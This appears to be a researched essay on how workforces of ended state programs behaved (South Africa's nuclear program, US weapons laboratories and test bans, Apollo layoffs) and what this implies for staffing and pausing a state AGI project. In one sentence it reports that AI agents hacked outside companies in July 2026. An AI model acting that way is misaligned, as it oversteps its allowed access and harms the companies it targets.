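# What happens to weapons scientists when state programs end, and what it implies for a state AGI project

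## What happens to the people when a weapons program ends

In March 1994, 16 people who had lost their jobs in South Africa's nuclear weapons program threatened to reveal its secrets to the highest bidder. They wanted better severance pay, according to the University of Pretoria's *Proliferation Risk Assessment of Former Nuclear Explosives/Weapons Program Personnel* (2007), a survey of the program's former staff.

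States close weapons programs, and large prestige programs such as moon landings, because of treaties, budget cuts or changes of government, or because the job is done. Each closure leaves a workforce with years of training in something the state no longer wants. This raises two fears. The first is that staff may resist a planned closure by lobbying politicians, warning that the country will be unsafe without their work, or proposing new work for themselves. The second is proliferation, since dismissed experts may take what they know to a state or group that lacked it. The South African threat is an example of the second, and the US Defense Intelligence Agency noted it within weeks in *South Africa* (1994), a telegram of 15 April.

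### How the two fears pull against each other

Resistance takes organization and someone with access to ministers or legislators, and it helps if a town or an industry backs the staff. Proliferation can take as little as one person with the right knowledge and a buyer. A country can therefore have one problem without much of the other. President F. W. de Klerk halted South Africa's program in September 1989, immediately after taking office. The program was so secret that its staff of about 230 could hardly have campaigned for it in public. The threat to sell came more than four years after the halt.

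Both fears depend heavily on the outside option, meaning the best job a person could take on leaving the present one. For resistance the effect runs one way. An engineer who can walk into an equally good post loses little when the program closes, and has little reason to write to a legislator about it. An engineer facing unemployment has every reason to. (Some people defend a program because they believe in it, of course, and a job offer does nothing about that.)

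The effect on proliferation depends on who offers the job. Suppose a metallurgist has spent years shaping enriched uranium into weapon parts. If a steelmaker hires her at her old salary, she has less need of a foreign government's money, and her memory of the work slowly fades. If a foreign arms manufacturer hires her, she is just as well paid, but she works every day with people who would like to know what she knows. A strong job market could end the resistance while scattering the staff to places where their former government cannot monitor them.

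The Pretoria study's model of this risk contains the same tension. In the model, secrets move only if a buyer can find former staff who know technical details of designs or production and who are willing or coerced to talk. They might be willing because they sympathize with the buyer's cause, are careless about secrecy, or want money. According to the study, money would probably tempt people more if the closure cost them income or left them with a grudge. But the model also counts a job in a foreign nuclear or arms industry as a risk in itself. So a job abroad can remove the financial motive while increasing a person's exposure to buyers.

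This model is plausible but still mostly theoretical. The study's five formal hypotheses concern qualifications, jobs, income and satisfaction. None concerns an actual transfer of secrets, so the claim that hardship leads to betrayal remains an assumption.

The remedies conflict as well. A government that keeps its weapons experts on the payroll, for instance through a follow-on program (a new project for an existing team), leaves fewer for a foreign buyer to hire. But it also preserves the team, with its directors, budget and interest in restarting the old work. Dismissing everyone breaks up that lobby, but the government then loses track of the individuals. The Pretoria study suggests that people who think the government was wrong to end the program may feel less bound to keep its secrets. If so, a bitter fight over closure could make the aftermath more dangerous.

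### Who works in a weapons program

Most people who work in a weapons program are not physicists who know how to design a bomb. South Africa's program is convenient to study because it was small. It had about 70 staff in the early 1980s, about 230 by 1989, and roughly 400 over its whole life. Only about half of the 1989 staff worked directly on nuclear explosives or weapons. The percentages below come from the 118 former employees in the Pretoria sample. They are only rough proportions, because the former employees chose whether to reply and the study reports a margin of error of up to 13 percentage points.

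During the 1970s, a division of nine groups did the work within the Atomic Energy Board, the state's civilian nuclear body. Theoretical physicists wrote the computer programs that predicted whether and how powerfully a device would explode. Reactor engineers designed and assembled the device. One metallurgy group converted enriched uranium gas into metal, and another made the metal into components. Other groups built the electronics, ran an experimental reactor, worked out how to place a device underground for a test, and designed facilities to produce materials for thermonuclear bombs.

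In 1980 the state arms company, Armscor, took over and set about turning the device into a usable weapon. The mix of people changed with the task:

| Professional background | Explosives program, 1970s | Weapons plant, 1980s |
|---|---|---|
| Physics | 19.4% | 4.4% |
| Electrical and electronic engineering | 5.6% | 25.0% |

Most of the physics design was finished by then. The remaining work was to make the warheads safe and reliable and to build the systems to arm and control them. The new plant was separate from its parent company's main site, so it also needed its own administrative and support staff. A mature program of this kind employs fewer bomb designers than an outsider might guess, and many people whose training any electronics firm could use.

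The staff were well educated, though not all had academic backgrounds. About 11 percent held doctorates and another 25 percent master's degrees, while roughly a third had technical-college diplomas, mostly in mechanical or electrical engineering. A third reported management posts, but this figure is probably inflated, according to the study, because people gave the last position they had held. Eleven percent, including lawyers, social workers, photographers and graphic artists, had trained in the human sciences or art.

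The Pretoria study proposes ranking staff by how much they know that a foreign buyer would want. It puts engineers first, followed by scientists and then other technical staff, and places senior managers above their juniors. Security guards and clerks would know little about designs or production. On that view, only part of the workforce consists of weapons experts, people whose work gave them direct knowledge of how to design or produce the weapon. But guards and clerks also have reason to resist closure, because they lose their jobs too, and their votes count as much as a designer's.

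### Why other work can be hard to find

On average, the South African respondents left the program at 37, after seven and a half years, with most of their careers still ahead of them. Three things can hinder those careers.

The first is skill. About a quarter of the respondents (25.9 percent) said the closure had made some of their specialized knowledge or skills obsolete. That is a minority, which fits the ordinary engineering background of much of the staff. But for that quarter, the most specialized part of their ability, including tacit knowledge (skill gained by practice, which documents do not fully convey), may have no civilian market. A foreign weapons program might be the only employer that would pay extra for it.

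Secrecy makes it harder for former employees to find new work. More than half of the respondents recalled being told that everything about the program was still top secret and that they could disclose nothing. Others believed that only the technical details were off limits, and many could not remember any specific briefing. Some complained that secrecy had left gaps in their CVs. One former employee was asked, three years after the termination, to sign a form denying all knowledge of the project. It is hard to see how a person in that position could explain his past work to a new employer or find a referee who is free to vouch for it.

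Location mattered a great deal in Russia, and less in South Africa, where the weapons plant lay west of Pretoria and staff could look for work around the capital. The Soviet Union put its nuclear weapons work in ten closed cities, towns built around a weapons site, where entry and exit were restricted. The Pretoria study cites an estimate that about 750,000 people lived in them, of whom 125,000 worked in the weapons enterprises. When the main employer in such a town stops paying, the neighbors are looking for work too, and a private firm has little reason to move in. A government could find jobs one by one for 400 South Africans, but not for 125,000 Russians.

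### Why the question has reached AI

This history is relevant to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most cognitive work, because some people want a government to build it. A state AGI project would be a government-led program with its own staff, computers and secrecy rules. If the government later decided to pause, limit or end the project, it would have to deal with a specialized workforce, much as earlier governments did.

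The idea of a state AGI project gained attention in June 2024, when Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay series *Situational Awareness*. He forecast that the American government would be running some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, and imagined a core team of a few hundred researchers moving to a secure location. That team would be about the size of South Africa's weapons program, and its isolation would somewhat resemble that of a closed city.

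Five months later the idea had official backers. The first recommendation in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like" program to race to AGI and acquire it. The comparison is with the wartime program that built the first atomic bombs. The commission, which advises Congress, approved its report unanimously, with all 12 members voting. It proposed two specific measures:

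- Congress would give the executive branch broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies, and the money to pay for them.
- The defense secretary would give items in the AI supply chain a "DX Rating", a status that puts a project's orders ahead of others.

Neither measure addresses how the program might end or what would happen to its staff. The reliance on contracts also suggests that many of the staff would be company employees who could return to their employers, unlike the residents of a closed city. Commissioners were still arguing for the program in February 2025, when Axios (2025) interviewed two of them.

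On the day the commission's report came out, the journalist who writes The Obsolete Newsletter complained that it called for a militarized race on "threadbare evidence". In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang objected in *Superintelligence Strategy* that rivals would respond if the United States raced for a decisive advantage, perhaps by sabotaging the project or escalating. Gibbons (2026) argued in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear analogies were misdirecting AI policy.

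In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) warns that a careless project could damage national security more than leaving things as they are. She takes no position on whether the United States should centralize AGI development, and reports that experts disagree on how likely it is. She wants the project's leaders to keep the option of abandoning the race if the evidence shows that they cannot build AGI safely, with risk thresholds that force a halt and emergency pauses that either leaders or technical staff can trigger. The attitude of the staff is therefore part of the safety design, because the power to call a pause is less useful if engineers expect to lose their careers by using it.

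Hastings-Woodhouse also says the government might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry for national defense, to take so much computing power that nobody outside the project could train a leading model. It is disputed whether the Act allows this. If the government did it, the project's staff would also lose many of their options for similar work elsewhere in the United States.

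The United States had announced no state AGI project by mid-November 2026, though some of its programs borrow the language of one. The closest in name is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. American officials compared its urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project, according to Huxiu's *美国正式启动创世纪计划* (2026), a Chinese account of the program. But the White House's *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* page describes it as a joint effort by 15 federal agencies, industry, universities and the national laboratories to use AI for science. In July 2026 the Department of Energy chose 278 projects from more than 5,000 applications, in fields such as nuclear energy, new materials and quantum computing. Universities lead 168 of them and companies only 19. The program has more than $5 billion in federal commitments, but no single AGI team that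 could be closed.

The Super Intelligence Force sounds closer to a state AGI project, but Trump's announcement of 4 October 2026 did not give it a laboratory. The announcement, reprinted in RedState's *Trump Unveils New Super Intelligence Force After White House Accord* (2026), gave it the job of coordinating federal efforts and the government's dealings with companies and the public. InfoCom's *Ο Τραμπ ανακοίνωσε ομάδα για την AI μετά τη συμφωνία αυτορρύθμισης* (2026), a Greek news report, noted that Trump left its actions and oversight powers unspecified. In Congress, a list of proposals for the annual defense bill from With Honor (2026) includes two on AGI, neither of which would build it. One would assess China's progress toward AGI, and the other would have the Pentagon address the threats it poses.

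Private companies still develop the leading American models, now under a White House accord that commits them to accept outside evaluators. A secret program, in the United States or elsewhere, would not be announced, but on the public record the American state AGI project remains a proposal, and the people most likely to staff it work for private firms. Some of them have already called for restraint. After OpenAI's agents hacked outside companies in July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI developers signed a letter asking the industry to "pace the frontier", as the Townhall opinion column *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026) recounts. The letter is evidence against the fear of resistance, although signing a letter about a whole industry is a smaller sacrifice than losing one's own program.

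Better evidence has to come from workforces that actually faced a closure, a cut or a ban:

- 1958–1996: American weapons laboratories oppose limits on nuclear testing.
- Late 1960s to 1972: NASA and its contractors lay off Apollo workers as the moon program winds down.
- 1989–1994: South Africa dismantles its nuclear weapons and dismisses many of the people who built them.
- 1991 onward: the Soviet Union collapses, and its weapons experts decide whether to leave.
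- Early 1990s onward: foreign governments pay former Soviet weapons scientists to do civilian research at home.
- 1990s: defense plants and closed cities attempt conversion to civilian production.
- 1993: the US Congress cancels the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant particle accelerator in Texas, and some of its physicists go into finance.

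## How weapons laboratories fought nuclear test bans, and the bargain that followed

A nuclear test ban forbids countries from exploding nuclear devices, either anywhere (a comprehensive ban) or in certain places, such as the atmosphere. A weapons program can continue under a ban, but it loses the experiments designers use to find out whether a new weapon works. Test bans therefore threatened the main business of Los Alamos in New Mexico and Livermore in California, the two laboratories that designed every American nuclear weapon. The Federation of American Scientists (1978), a group that favored arms control, disputed the laboratory leaders' view that the laboratories had to stay open indefinitely.

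The laboratories resisted test bans on and off for about four decades. There is little evidence that they ever defeated one by themselves, but they helped weaken the terms. When a limit did come, they usually got new work or money with it.

### How the resistance worked

The laboratories' main advantage was knowledge. A warhead contains high explosive, plutonium or uranium, and electronics, some of which change with age. Someone has to judge whether an old warhead would still explode with the intended force, and whether a newly made part would behave like the original. The designers are best placed to judge this because they have the test data, much of it secret.

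Laboratory directors also had access to policymakers, briefing presidents and testifying in Congress. The U.S. Senate (1977) hearings on a test ban include statements by Harold Agnew, the director of Los Alamos, and Roger Batzel, the director of Livermore, and letters the two men had written to Representative Jack Kemp.

A president cannot easily overrule a laboratory director who says he can no longer vouch for the arsenal. For the director, vouching for a warhead that later fails is a terrible mistake, far worse than asking for an unnecessary test that wastes some money. An honest director could therefore lean toward testing without considering his laboratory's budget.

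Checking such doubts requires scientists who have security clearances but do not work for the laboratories. President Eisenhower brought a committee of scientific advisers into the White House in late 1957. The Nixon administration dismantled that advisory system after some top scientists publicly turned against its policies, according to the thesis *Scientists and the Ethics of Cold War Weapons Research*. Later presidents still had science advisers, but fewer independent experts who could challenge the laboratories.

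Finally, the laboratories and their allies wanted guarantees of other work as compensation for any limits on testing. Officials were often willing to give these guarantees, and sometimes offered them before testing was limited.

### Clean bombs and the moratorium, 1957–1961

Eisenhower had already considered stopping nuclear tests. In August 1956 he told Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, that the United States could afford a test ban, because the physicist Isidor Rabi had told him that American weapons were better than Soviet ones. The remark appears in *Notes for Chapter Nineteen*, from the source notes to *Brotherhood of the Bomb*, a history of the leading weapons physicists. In May 1957 Eisenhower asked Strauss whether the program had reached the stage of "overrefining" its weapons, according to a *Memorandum of Conference with the President* (1957), but he approved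 the next year's program anyway.

According to the National Security Archive's history of the period, Strauss fervently supported testing and played down the danger of radioactive fallout. On 24 June 1957 he brought three scientists connected with Livermore to the White House: Ernest Lawrence, who had helped found the laboratory; Edward Teller, who had helped invent the hydrogen bomb; and the physicist Mark Mills. They told Eisenhower that several more years of testing could produce "clean" bombs, which would release very little fallout.

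This argument was effective because fallout was a major reason the public opposed testing, and the clean bomb made fallout a reason to continue testing. Eisenhower could not easily judge the physics himself. Norris Bradbury, then director of Los Alamos, had warned that a cleaner bomb would be less powerful, but Strauss ignored him, according to Brotherhood of the Bomb.

The armed forces had shown limited interest in clean bombs. In July 1958 the Atomic Energy Commission's members agreed to try again to persuade the Defense Department to request more of them, and planned to bring the laboratory directors to a meeting with the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's senior military officers. Teller had meanwhile argued for clean bombs publicly in *Life* magazine. It looks as if the laboratories were promoting a weapon that the military didn't much want, though this doesn't prove that the scientists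 were insincere.

The argument may have delayed a halt to testing, but it did not prevent one. In 1958, when officials disagreed about how well cheating could be detected, a panel under the physicist Hans Bethe studied whether stopping tests was technically feasible. Its members included Harold Brown from Livermore, and Carson Mark and Roderick Spence from Los Alamos. Bethe, Brown and colleagues wrote to the White House that every member concurred in the report. Weapons scientists could evidently agree on an assessment of a ban, at least when they shared a panel with outsiders. That August Eisenhower announced that the United States would suspend testing, and the moratorium began at the end of October.

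The laboratories already had a promise of work by then. On 1 July 1958 Willard Libby, the Commission's acting chairman, wrote to Teller that the laboratories were valuable national assets and must do important work even under a test ban or a disarmament agreement. He thought that during a moratorium they could spend 18 months or two years just analyzing the results of recent tests.

The Soviet Union ended the moratorium by resuming tests in September 1961, and the United States followed two weeks later. In a speech the following March, President Kennedy rejected another uninspected moratorium, partly because of the workforce. He argued that a free society could not keep its best scientists preparing for an experiment that might never happen. The designers' job prospects elsewhere had become an argument for testing, because if they could easily find better work, the government had to give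 them something to do or lose them.

### The safeguards of 1963

In 1963 Kennedy signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. The Senate still had to approve it, and Congress had its own channels to the experts. A year earlier, *Letter from Rep. Holifield and Sen. Jackson to President Kennedy* (1962) reported that Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy was holding closed sessions on how well the United States could detect nuclear explosions.

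The Joint Chiefs backed the treaty on condition that the government adopt four "safeguards":

- an active program of underground tests
- modern laboratories, with research good enough to attract and keep scientists
- readiness to resume atmospheric tests quickly
- better means of detecting foreign tests.

Kennedy accepted the safeguards, and the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19. The first safeguard left the laboratories most of their old work. The second was, in effect, a follow-on program, because it promised research that would keep their teams together. The treaty ended the fallout from American tests, but the United States conducted more than half of all its nuclear tests after the treaty. The largest underground test, Cannikin, exploded a device of nearly five megatons beneath an Alaskan island in 1971, as a trial of a warhead for a missile defense system.

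The underground testing program, one of the safeguards that had made the treaty acceptable, also became a reason to oppose further limits. In 1966, three years after the treaty, the head of the government's arms control agency proposed limiting the size of underground tests. The Atomic Energy Commission objected that this would "impose serious inhibitions" on the program, according to *The Test Ban Challenge* (Burr, 2010), a collection of declassified documents with commentary.

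The laboratories had not been united in 1963. Teller urged senators to reject the treaty, while Bradbury, who still directed Los Alamos and had as much at stake as anyone, supported it. But the treaty allowed underground testing to continue, so his support is weak evidence of how he would have viewed a complete ban as director.

### Agnew, Batzel and Carter, 1978

President Carter wanted a complete ban. He took office in January 1977, and by the end of that year American, Soviet and British negotiators had agreed on 90 to 95 percent of a treaty with no end date, according to Leonard (2012), in *Comprehensive Contradiction*, a Columbia University history thesis based on declassified papers. During 1978 Carter's position shrank:

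| Date | American position |
|---|---|
| Start of 1978 | A permanent ban on all nuclear explosions |
| 20 May | A five-year ban |
| 25 September | A three-year ban |

Both times, Carter also told his officials that testing would resume when the ban expired unless other measures had kept the stockpile reliable.

About two years after retiring, Agnew took credit for turning Carter against the test ban. He told Mulkin, in an interview in *The View from San Diego*, that he and Batzel had met Carter for almost two hours after Energy Secretary James Schlesinger intervened. "There's no question in my mind that Roger and I turned Carter around," he said, citing the number of enemies they had made on the other side as evidence. He said Carter had planned to introduce the ban but did not after hearing their facts.

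The meeting may well have mattered, but Agnew overstated its result. Carter never dropped the ban. He told the Soviets about the three-year version in September 1978, and negotiations continued into 1980. He also repeatedly refused to permit tests in the kiloton range, a central demand of the treaty's opponents. (One kiloton equals 1,000 tons of TNT, and the Hiroshima bomb was 12 to 15 kilotons.) Donald Kerr, who ran the Energy Department's defense programs, told a White House meeting in July that the department could certify the weapons' continuing reliability only with tests of three to five kilotons.

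The laboratories' influence on the treaty's length is easier to trace, although they shared it with others. According to Burr, the lab directors, Schlesinger and the Joint Chiefs objected that Carter's officials had left them out of the five-year decision, and then got the period cut to three years. Schlesinger argued at a June meeting that if Carter would not allow kiloton tests, keeping the country's capabilities depended on whether the ban lasted three years or five, according to the minutes in the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Conclusions of a Special Coordination Committee Meeting*. Kerr accepted the three-year ban in July. In August he testified that serious stockpile problems were unlikely in so short a time, but he made his department's support conditional on testing resuming automatically afterward.

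Carter's concessions to opponents at home lost him support abroad. Soviet diplomats had welcomed the five-year proposal, but they suspected that the three-year version would let the Americans collect intelligence on Soviet soil and then resume testing. In November 1978 they declined to commit to elaborate monitoring if the treaty was going to lapse. India's prime minister, Morarji Desai, had intended to join a five-year ban, and wrote to Carter in distress when he read reports that the ban would last three years and allow low-kiloton tests. The domestic opponents had failed to get the ban withdrawn, but they had helped make it less attractive to the countries whose signatures Carter wanted.

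Weapons scientists also gave Carter the opposite advice. In August 1978 Bradbury, by then retired, wrote to him with Carson Mark, the former head of theoretical physics at Los Alamos, and Richard Garwin, a physicist who had worked on the first hydrogen bomb. They argued that the country could keep its existing weapons reliable without nuclear tests. Technicians could take warheads apart, inspect them, test the non-nuclear components and remake worn parts to the original specifications. They said the laboratories had very rarely exploded a stockpiled weapon just to check that it worked. In June, Secretary of State Cyrus Vance had asked Carter why the laboratories had not carried out such tests routinely if they were so critical, and added that no certified weapon had ever failed to explode.

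Vance's question was a good one, but the laboratories still had a case. A weapon can pass inspection and still have a flaw that only a nuclear explosion would reveal, and suppliers sometimes stop making the original materials. The argument was still going in 1987, when Ray Kidder, a Livermore physicist, reviewed a decade of test results for Congress. *Maintaining the U.S. Stockpile of Nuclear Weapons* (Kidder, 1987) concluded that the record justified a high degree of confidence in the existing stockpile. That same year, *Report to Congress on Stockpile Reliability, Weapon Remanufacture* (Miller, Brown and Alonso, 1987) presented Livermore's case for continued testing, with a history of past stockpile problems. People with access to the same secrets disagreed, so an outsider could not settle the matter simply by asking someone with a clearance.

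### Why the laboratories opposed the bans

The simplest explanation for the laboratories' opposition to test bans is that testing paid their bills. Agnew rejected this, telling Mulkin in an interview that people from a national laboratory had credibility because everyone knew they had "nothing personal to gain". His claim was fair about profits, since a laboratory has no shareholders, but less so about jobs and budgets. In the same interview he praised the freedom he had once had to move money between projects, and observed that federal cuts fell on private companies before they fell on the laboratories.

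Fear of unemployment does not explain Agnew's own conduct, though. He left Los Alamos in March 1979 to become president of General Atomic, a reactor company, and gave pay as one of his reasons. A technician at the Nevada test site probably had worse job prospects, but directors and senior officials, whose prospects were unusually good, made most of the arguments in the surviving record.

A stronger version of the livelihood explanation is that leaders may defend their institution's budget and standing even when their own careers are safe. In Leonard's account, Kerr testified against a treaty his own president supported because the Energy Department, which ran the weapons program, had an interest in further testing. Kerr later succeeded Agnew as director of Los Alamos, which suggests an even closer interest, but he would also have been a natural choice for the job if he already believed in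 testing.

Sincere belief is hard to separate from self-interest here. Designers learn their trade through tests, which sometimes surprise them, so they may reasonably come to distrust calculations alone. People who share that view are also more likely to stay and be promoted. Siegfried Hecker, a later director of Los Alamos, called testing "such an emotional issue" in an interview with the Nuclear Museum (2001). Agnew was still discussing a possible need for tests 26 years after he left the laboratory, when his salary no longer depended on them (Palevsky 2005, *Interview with Harold M. Agnew*).

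Some weapons scientists supported a comprehensive ban. In a debate in Physics Today (1983), a physicist with 26 years at Livermore backed one and blamed the laboratories for obstructing it. Herbert York, Livermore's first director, became Carter's chief negotiator for the treaty. In *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Herbert York* (American Archive of Public Broadcasting, 1988), he said he had spent his life both "making weapons" and "talking peace". Employment at a laboratory did not dictate a person's opinion. Still, Bradbury, Mark and York had all left the laboratories by the time they argued for a comprehensive ban, as one would expect if the institution exerted some pressure.

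The Joint Chiefs also opposed a comprehensive ban, partly for their own reasons. They came out against it in March 1977, more than a year before Carter shortened it, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Summary of JCS Positions and Statements on Nuclear Testing* (1980). They doubted that the United States could catch Soviet cheating, and they did not believe that a ban would stop other countries from building bombs. But they also relied on the laboratories. At a May 1978 meeting, according to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Conclusions of a Special Coordination Committee and Presidential Review Committee*, their chairman, General David Jones, gave two reasons for opposing the ban: verification, and the laboratory directors' opinion that they could not keep adequate confidence in the stockpile without testing. The Chiefs' opposition was therefore only partly independent of the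 directors'.

Carter's political advisers worried instead that a Senate fight over the test ban would damage SALT II, a treaty limiting Soviet and American long-range weapons. In July 1978, Carter decided that SALT mattered more. According to the Office of the Historian, British objections to monitoring stations, continued disputes over verification and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan also hurt the ban's chances. The laboratories were one cause among several, and probably not the decisive one. Their doubts mattered mainly because they gave other opponents a technical argument that Carter found hard to dismiss.

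Better evidence could separate the motives. If technical doubt drove the directors, their objections should have weakened as the proposed ban became shorter, because a warhead ages less in three years than in thirty. At the May 1978 meeting, General Jones acknowledged that the directors had been commenting on a permanent ban, and officials agreed to ask them about a shorter one. The directors' private answers would be better evidence than Agnew's recollections. Kerr's August condition looks more like a defense of the testing program than a fear of aging warheads, though he might have replied that a test team without a future would break up. It would also help to know whether the same people changed their views after leaving, and whether their confidence changed when the budget did but the weapons did not.

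### Stockpile stewardship, 1992–1999

The 1990s nearly provided that last comparison. The United States carried out its last nuclear test in September 1992. Congress had just restricted further tests and required the president to produce a plan for a comprehensive ban by the end of September 1996. The laboratories faced the loss of testing soon after the end of the Cold War, which had been their main reason for existing.

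The Clinton administration's answer was stockpile stewardship, a program to maintain warheads with inspections, computer simulations and experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. In June 1978, Vance had proposed to Carter a modest safeguards program based on computer simulation and stricter quality control. Clinton's program was much bigger. The administration planned to spend about $4 billion a year for ten years, and by 1999 the annual cost was about $4.5 billion. The money paid for some of the world's fastest computers and for the National Ignition Facility, a giant laser at Livermore that eventually cost about $3.5 billion.

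In August 1995 Clinton announced that he would seek a ban on all nuclear explosions, however small. He said the energy secretary and the laboratory directors had assured him that stewardship could maintain the arsenal without tests, and he asked Congress to support the program for a decade and beyond. He attached safeguards much like Kennedy's, including modern laboratories able to attract scientists and the ability to resume testing. Another safeguard allowed the country to leave the treaty if officials could no longer certify a critical type of warhead. Earlier that month JASON, a group of outside scientists who advise the government on secret matters, had concluded that the United States did not need small tests to stay confident in its existing weapons.

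Clinton signed the treaty in 1996, but the Senate did not vote on it until October 1999. The directors of the three weapons laboratories testified a few days before the vote. They supported stewardship and thought it had a good chance of success, but they would not guarantee that it could replace testing indefinitely. Paul Robinson of Sandia, which engineers the non-nuclear parts of warheads, was the most skeptical. Burr describes the laboratories' support for the treaty as "lukewarm" at best. The treaty needed a two-thirds majority, and the Senate rejected it by 51 votes to 48. Burr puts much of the blame on Republican conservatives who forced a vote before the administration had made a serious case. Warmer testimony might have moved a few senators, but it is hard to believe that it would have won the nineteen more votes the treaty needed.

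Critics thought the laboratories had done very well out of the test ban they had fought. Silverstein and Cockburn (1996), writing in the partisan newsletter *CounterPunch*, charged that Los Alamos and Livermore would "stay in business" through subcritical experiments such as Rebound and Holog, which use conventional explosives to compress plutonium without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. Other critics pointed out that stewardship cost more per year than the Cold War average for comparable work, even after adjusting for inflation.

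Defenders reasonably replied that without tests, the laboratories needed other ways to find flaws, as well as challenging work for the designers who would have to interpret the results. But the method Bradbury, Mark and Garwin had recommended in 1978, inspecting warheads and remaking their parts to the old specifications, would have needed fewer new machines and probably fewer designers. Some of the extra money paid for better science, and some presumably secured the directors' cooperation, although no one can say how much.

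The directors' change of position fits the institutional explanation fairly well. In 1978 their predecessors said they could not maintain adequate confidence without testing. By 1995 the directors were willing to try, with a well-funded program in place of the tests. Better computers and the end of the arms race also help explain the change, so it does not show that the government simply bought their agreement.

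If the government did buy the laboratories' consent, it got their agreement to a halt in testing but only weak support for a permanent treaty. It also preserved two design laboratories with expert staff, large budgets and the standing to judge whether the arrangement was working. In 2010, the American moratorium was in its eighteenth year and President Obama hoped to bring the treaty back to the Senate, but the laboratories were again raising questions about the reliability of the country's warheads.

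## Apollo layoffs and the pressure for a follow-on program

The weapons laboratories could warn a president that his arsenal might fail without them. NASA had no similar argument for Apollo, because after astronauts landed on the Moon in July 1969, the United States could stop going there without putting anyone in danger. NASA could instead point to the jobs its work supported, and in January 1972, after most of the Apollo workforce had gone, it won a follow-on program, the Space Shuttle.

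### A decline that began before the Moon landing

NASA's programs employed 394,000 people in 1966 and 144,000 in 1971, according to *The Space Shuttle Decision* (Heppenheimer, 1999), a history published by NASA. Most worked for contractors such as Boeing and North American Rockwell, so the agency could cut their jobs by letting contracts end.

NASA's budget began to fall in 1966, three years before the first landing. The foreword to the *NASA Historical Data Book, 1958-1968*, by Van Nimmen, Bruno and Rosholt (1976), attributes the lower costs of 1967 and 1968 to Apollo's shift from development and procurement to operations. Designing and building a Moon rocket takes far more people than flying one, so a crash program with a single goal can lose many of its builders before it succeeds.

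At first, people leaving Apollo could find similar work. Total employment in the aerospace industry peaked in 1967, a year in which Boeing hired 37,000 people as it geared up to build the 747 airliner. Then the industry's other customers cut back too. Military procurement fell from $23.3 billion in 1968 to $18.4 billion three years later as the Vietnam War wound down, and in 1970 a recession dried up orders for airliners. Heppenheimer's figures, in which the groups overlap, show how far employment fell:

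| Group | Earlier level | Later level |
|---|---|---|
| NASA programs, including contractors | 394,000 (1966) | 144,000 (1971) |
| All US aerospace workers | over 1.4 million (1967) | 900,000 (mid-1971) |
| Aerospace scientists and engineers | 235,000 (1968) | 145,000 (1972) |
| Boeing's commercial airplane group | 83,700 (1968) | 20,750 (late 1971) |

Seattle, Boeing's home city, suffered most visibly. On 28 July 1969, eight days after the first Moon landing, Boeing disclosed that attrition had cut its workforce by more than 12,000 that year, according to HistoryLink. Mass layoffs followed in 1970, and unemployment in the area reached 14 percent, the highest in the country. Two real-estate agents put up a billboard asking the last person leaving Seattle to turn out the lights, and Kobe, Seattle's sister city in Japan, sent food parcels.

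Seattle's slump had more to do with Boeing's airliner business than with the end of Apollo, although Boeing had built the first stage of the Apollo rocket. The company had borrowed heavily to develop the 747, the plane's engines arrived late, and at the bottom of the market Boeing went 17 months without selling an airliner to a major American carrier. Engineers who lost jobs in space, defense or civil aviation could not easily move to one of the other two, because all three were shrinking at once.

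### What happened to the engineers

In April 1971 the Labor Department estimated that 75,000 to 100,000 engineers, scientists and technicians from aerospace and defense were out of work. Those who sought the department's help were typically between 35 and 54, had 11 to 20 years of highly specialized experience, and had earned $10,000 to $15,000 a year. Most of those who found new jobs early on took a pay cut, averaging about $2,500 a year, or roughly a sixth to a quarter of such a salary. These figures come from *Reemployment Assistance For Engineers, Scientists, And Technicians*, an audit by the General Accounting Office, which examined federal spending for Congress.

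Many engineers put off looking for work because they hoped to get their old jobs back. Civilian employers feared that an aerospace engineer would leave as soon as the industry recovered. Time magazine reported that some companies wrote "aerospace experience is not acceptable" in their job advertisements. Employers also thought that engineers used to government contracts paid too little attention to cost. Time interviewed Melvin Stevens, a 57-year-old engineer whom North American had laid off in April 1969. A year later he found a job with a state highway department, but he said he still considered himself unemployed because he was not in aerospace.

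The Labor Department had expected aerospace workers to follow jobs to other regions, as they had in the past. But a private employment agency told the auditors that about half of the professionals registered with it would not relocate, and the department found people especially reluctant to leave California and Florida. This made them harder to place and meant that many unemployed engineers would still be voting in those states in the 1972 election.

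Some of this distress came from the industry's usual employment practices. Gilinsky (1971), in *How Shall We Employ the Technically Trained?*, called aerospace unemployment a recurrent problem, because companies had stayed flexible by replacing older, experienced employees with new graduates. On that view, the Apollo layoffs were an unusually large instance of a problem that would happen again.

### The reemployment program of 1971

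President Nixon authorized the Technology Mobilization and Reemployment Program on 2 April 1971, shortly after Congress canceled the supersonic transport (SST), a government-funded airliner that Boeing was developing. The program had $42 million for two years. It paid up to $500 for an applicant to look for work outside his home area and up to $1,200 to move there. It also paid employers up to $2,700 toward retraining each new employee and set aside $2 million for studies of which industries could use aerospace skills.

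By the end of March 1973, 50,424 people had registered. The Labor Department reported that 29,855 of them had found jobs with the program's help, against a goal of 40,000. According to GAO, the reported total was too high, because local offices had claimed credit for people they had not helped and even for some who had never registered. Financial aid reached fewer people still:

| Type of aid | Goal | People aided |
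|---|---|---|
| Job search grants | 10,000 | 4,594 |
| Relocation grants | 10,000 | 1,819 |
| Retraining | 10,000 | 3,952 |

The program spent only $7.6 million of the $40 million available for this aid, partly because local offices concentrated on finding jobs nearby, where there were few. Over several months, the Los Angeles office contacted about 180 employers, found an estimated 316 openings and referred 1,025 people to them, of whom only 26 got jobs. The office in Van Nuys, also in Los Angeles, had 42 listed positions for about 1,100 job seekers.

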